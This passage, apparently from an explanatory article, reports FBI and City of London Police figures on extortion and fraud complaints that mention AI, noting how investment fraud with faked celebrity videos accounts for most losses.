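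Some agencies now ask directly about AI. In 2025, 1,764 extortion complaints to the FBI mentioned it, making up 2% of extortion complaints and 2.4% of extortion losses. The FBI only began using this label across its figures that year, so there are no earlier figures to compare. Because the label covers any complaint that mentions AI, it misses victims who don't recognise a fake and includes those who blame AI for a hand-made picture. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud in Britain, has figures for two years. Between 2024/25 and 2025/26, fraud reports in which victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 to 956, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of that increase must come from victims being quicker to suspect AI.

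Investment fraud, often with faked videos of celebrities, accounts for most of the losses in the FBI's AI figures and for the largest share of the British reports that mention AI. Losses averaged about $145,000 in American investment complaints that mentioned AI and about $1,700 in extortion complaints that did. Some of the most skilled criminals have therefore probably realised that they can earn far more with these tools by defrauding people with savings than by threatening a borrower over ₹3,000.
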